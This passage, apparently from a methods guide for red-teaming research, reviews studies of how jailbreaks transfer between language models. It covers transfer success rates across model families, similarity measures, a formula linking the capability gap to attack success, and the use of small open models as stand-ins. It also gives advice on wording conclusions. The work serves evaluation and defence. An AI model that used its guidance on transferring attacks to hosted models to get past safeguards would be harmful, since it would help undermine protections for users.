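Attacks hidden in images have carried over even less. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found only partial transfer, and only between nearly identical models (checkpoints of one model, or models with the same starting point and slightly different training data). *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* reports that transferable image attacks were extremely hard to obtain across more than 40 open models. Researchers shouldn't assume that an image attack carries over because a text attack did.

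### Transfer between families and sizes

Two studies suggest that attacks often carry over better within a model family than across families. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained an attacker to converse with one target model and then used it against others. *JailBound* (2026) developed attacks on one open model and reused them unchanged on others.

| Attacks developed on | Tested on | Relation | Success rate | Study |
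| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | Same family, larger | 64.2% | *Not All Turns Matter* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Different family | 45.3% | *Not All Turns Matter* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Different family | 43.2% | *Not All Turns Matter* |
| gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Same family, larger | 75.5% | *Not All Turns Matter* |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4.1 mini | Same developer, hosted | 76.1% | *Not All Turns Matter* |
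| gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o | Same developer, hosted | 71.1% | *Not All Turns Matter* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Different family | 41.2% | *JailBound* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Different family, hosted | 36.2% | *JailBound* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 | Different family, hosted | 29.5% | *JailBound* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Different family, hosted | 20.8% | *JailBound* |

The attacker trained on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 87.8% of the time on that model, about 24 points more than on the larger Qwen model and more than 40 points more than on the other families. Training against several targets at once made the attacks transfer more widely. In the Llama 2 result, by contrast, strings failed to transfer even between two sizes of one model. The two results differ in both attack method and model family, so they don't show which caused the contrast. One possible reason is that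 a conversational attacker, unlike a fixed string, can respond to what the new target writes.

*JailBound* lists provider safeguards, filtering, model size and training as possible reasons why the hosted models were more resistant, but does not separate their effects. The success rates in the table may also include requests that would have succeeded without any attack, so ΔASR, the gain over a no-attack baseline, would be a better measure of what transferred.

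A shared developer is only a rough guide to whether two models are similar. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured similarity directly for 20 open models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in the model's internal representation. Two models count as similar if each prompt has largely the same neighbours in both.

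The researchers also ran 33 jailbreak methods on 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts. They then tested whether an attack's average score on one model predicted its best score on another. Predictions were always good between very similar models, but varied between dissimilar ones. When the researchers trained a model to imitate another's harmless answers, the two became more similar and attacks carried over better. This suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer.

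These predictions cover which attacks will work on a second model but not how many will. If the five strongest attacks on one model are the only five that work on the second, the prediction is excellent, even though the second model resists nearly every attack. The similarity measure also requires the weights of both models, so an outside evaluator can't calculate it for a hosted model.

### Capability and generation

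Capability can help predict success on models that researchers haven't yet attacked. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, with 29 targets in all. The attackers wrote new prompts for every target, and an attack counted as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked. If a and t are the attacker's and target's scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the capability gap is

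δ = log[a / (1 − a)] − log[t / (1 − t)]

The median trend, which leaves out a few early Llama models, is

log[ASR / (1 − ASR)] = 1.73 × δ − 0.79

For an attacker that scores 62%, about the level of the strongest in the study, this predicts a success rate of 68% against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that also scores 62%, and 9% against one that scores 80%.

Researchers fitted a separate curve to each of several model families. The curve based only on open Qwen2.5 models best matched the results for more capable Gemini and OpenAI models, which were not used to fit it. The match was close, and it is the best evidence that researchers can extrapolate from open models to hosted ones. But a team that had studied only Llama 3 would have made a different prediction. A proper test of the method would require choosing the curve before attacking the new models.

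The four oldest Llama models in the study (Llama 2 in three sizes and Llama 3 8B) were far more robust than their capability would suggest. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that unusually heavy safety training is the reason. Later Llama models followed the general trend, so newer versions of a family aren't always more robust for their capability. OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction in the secret-key game, where GPT-4o was far more robust than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the history of one family would not have predicted the other's.

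The studies from 2023 to 2025 mostly tested models that providers have since replaced. Even *JailBound*, from November 2026, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic was about to retire. These studies show that transfer between models varies, but their success rates may not apply to the newest models.

### Small open models as stand-ins

Researchers who test small open models can freeze and inspect them, publish the exact files and run thousands of attempts at little cost. Attackers have the same advantages. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that no method with access only to a model's inputs and outputs can produce universal jailbreaks for large frontier models, so attackers would develop them on open models and reuse them on the frontier models. An evaluator who does the same is testing a realistic threat. This approach can work well. For example, an attacker trained on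 gpt-oss-20b succeeded on GPT-4.1 mini more than three quarters of the time.

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether a small model's response to a prompt can reveal a jailbreak before the prompt reaches the larger main model. In an example from the paper, a jailbreak written for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also drew an unsafe answer from OPT-125M. However, OPT-125M is a plain text predictor without safety training, so the jailbreak had no safeguard to overcome in that model.

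The main objection to stand-ins is that an attack's success rate on one may be higher or lower than on the real target, so it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. A small model may be easier to attack than a hosted product because it has weaker safety training and no filters. In *JailBound*, the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B was about twice that on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a small model can also make an attack look weaker than it is, because it may not understand a disguised request, as Hong and colleagues found with their downloadable models. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports several attacks that on average succeeded more often on other models than on the model they were written for.

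Researchers can check a stand-in by running some of the attacks on the hosted model too. In a hypothetical study, a team tries 1,000 attacks on a small model, and 300 work. It then tries 100 of these 300 on the hosted model, where 20 work, and 100 of the other 700, of which 5 work. The estimated success rate of the whole set on the hosted model is

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%

with a margin of error of about 3.8 points. If the team had skipped the small model and tried 200 of the 1,000 attacks at random on the hosted one, the margin would have been about 4.1 points. So the thousand extra runs barely improved the estimate.

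The small model's results were much more useful for finding attacks, since attacks that worked on it were four times as likely to work on the hosted model as those that failed. But about 95 of the 1,000 attacks should work on the hosted model, and the team would have missed an estimated 35 of them by discarding every attack that failed on the small one.

Small open models are therefore good for developing attacks, studying how a defence works and giving others something to reproduce, but they are a poor way to measure the risk of a particular product. A team that can't afford to test the product can still publish a useful result, as long as it names the small models it used and makes no claim about the product.

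### Wording the conclusion

Evertz and colleagues accept claims about a wider class of models only if the tested models are diverse and representative of that class. Even then, researchers should acknowledge that newer or differently configured models may behave differently.

The team in the email study wanted to claim that the leading models of most major AI developers are vulnerable, and set a threshold of four vulnerable models out of six. That threshold supports a claim only about most of the six developers tested. The team left out four others for lack of money, so there are at least ten major developers, and "most" of ten means at least six. All six tested models would therefore have to be vulnerable to support the original claim. If the team could afford to test the flagships of all ten, it wouldn't need to assume random sampling, because it would have tested every model the claim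 covers.

The table gives wordings for some common designs. Each would appear next to a full record of the versions and settings.

| Design and result | Wording it supports |
| --- | --- |
| One model, one success | "The attack can work on model X." |
| One model, no success in 100 independent attempts | "This attack's success rate on model X is probably below 3%. Other attacks may do better." |
| One hosted product with its filters on | "The attack worked on product X through its API from June 2 to 4." |
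| Four sizes from one family, all vulnerable | "All four tested models from family Y were vulnerable." |
| Five models chosen by the researchers | "Success rates ranged from 10 to 60% on the five models tested." |
| 12 of 12 models from four chosen families | "All 12 tested models, from four families, were vulnerable." |
| 12 of 12 models drawn at random from a dated list | "With 95% confidence, at least 78% of the models on the list were vulnerable." |
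| Every model on a dated list, all vulnerable | "All ten flagship models on the list were vulnerable." |
| Three models with and without a defence | "The defence reduced the success of these attacks on the three models tested." |
| Small open models only | "The attack worked on the two small models tested. We did not test larger or hosted models." |
| Attacks that worked on a small model, tried on a hosted one | "Of 100 attacks that worked on model Y, 20 also worked on hosted model X." |
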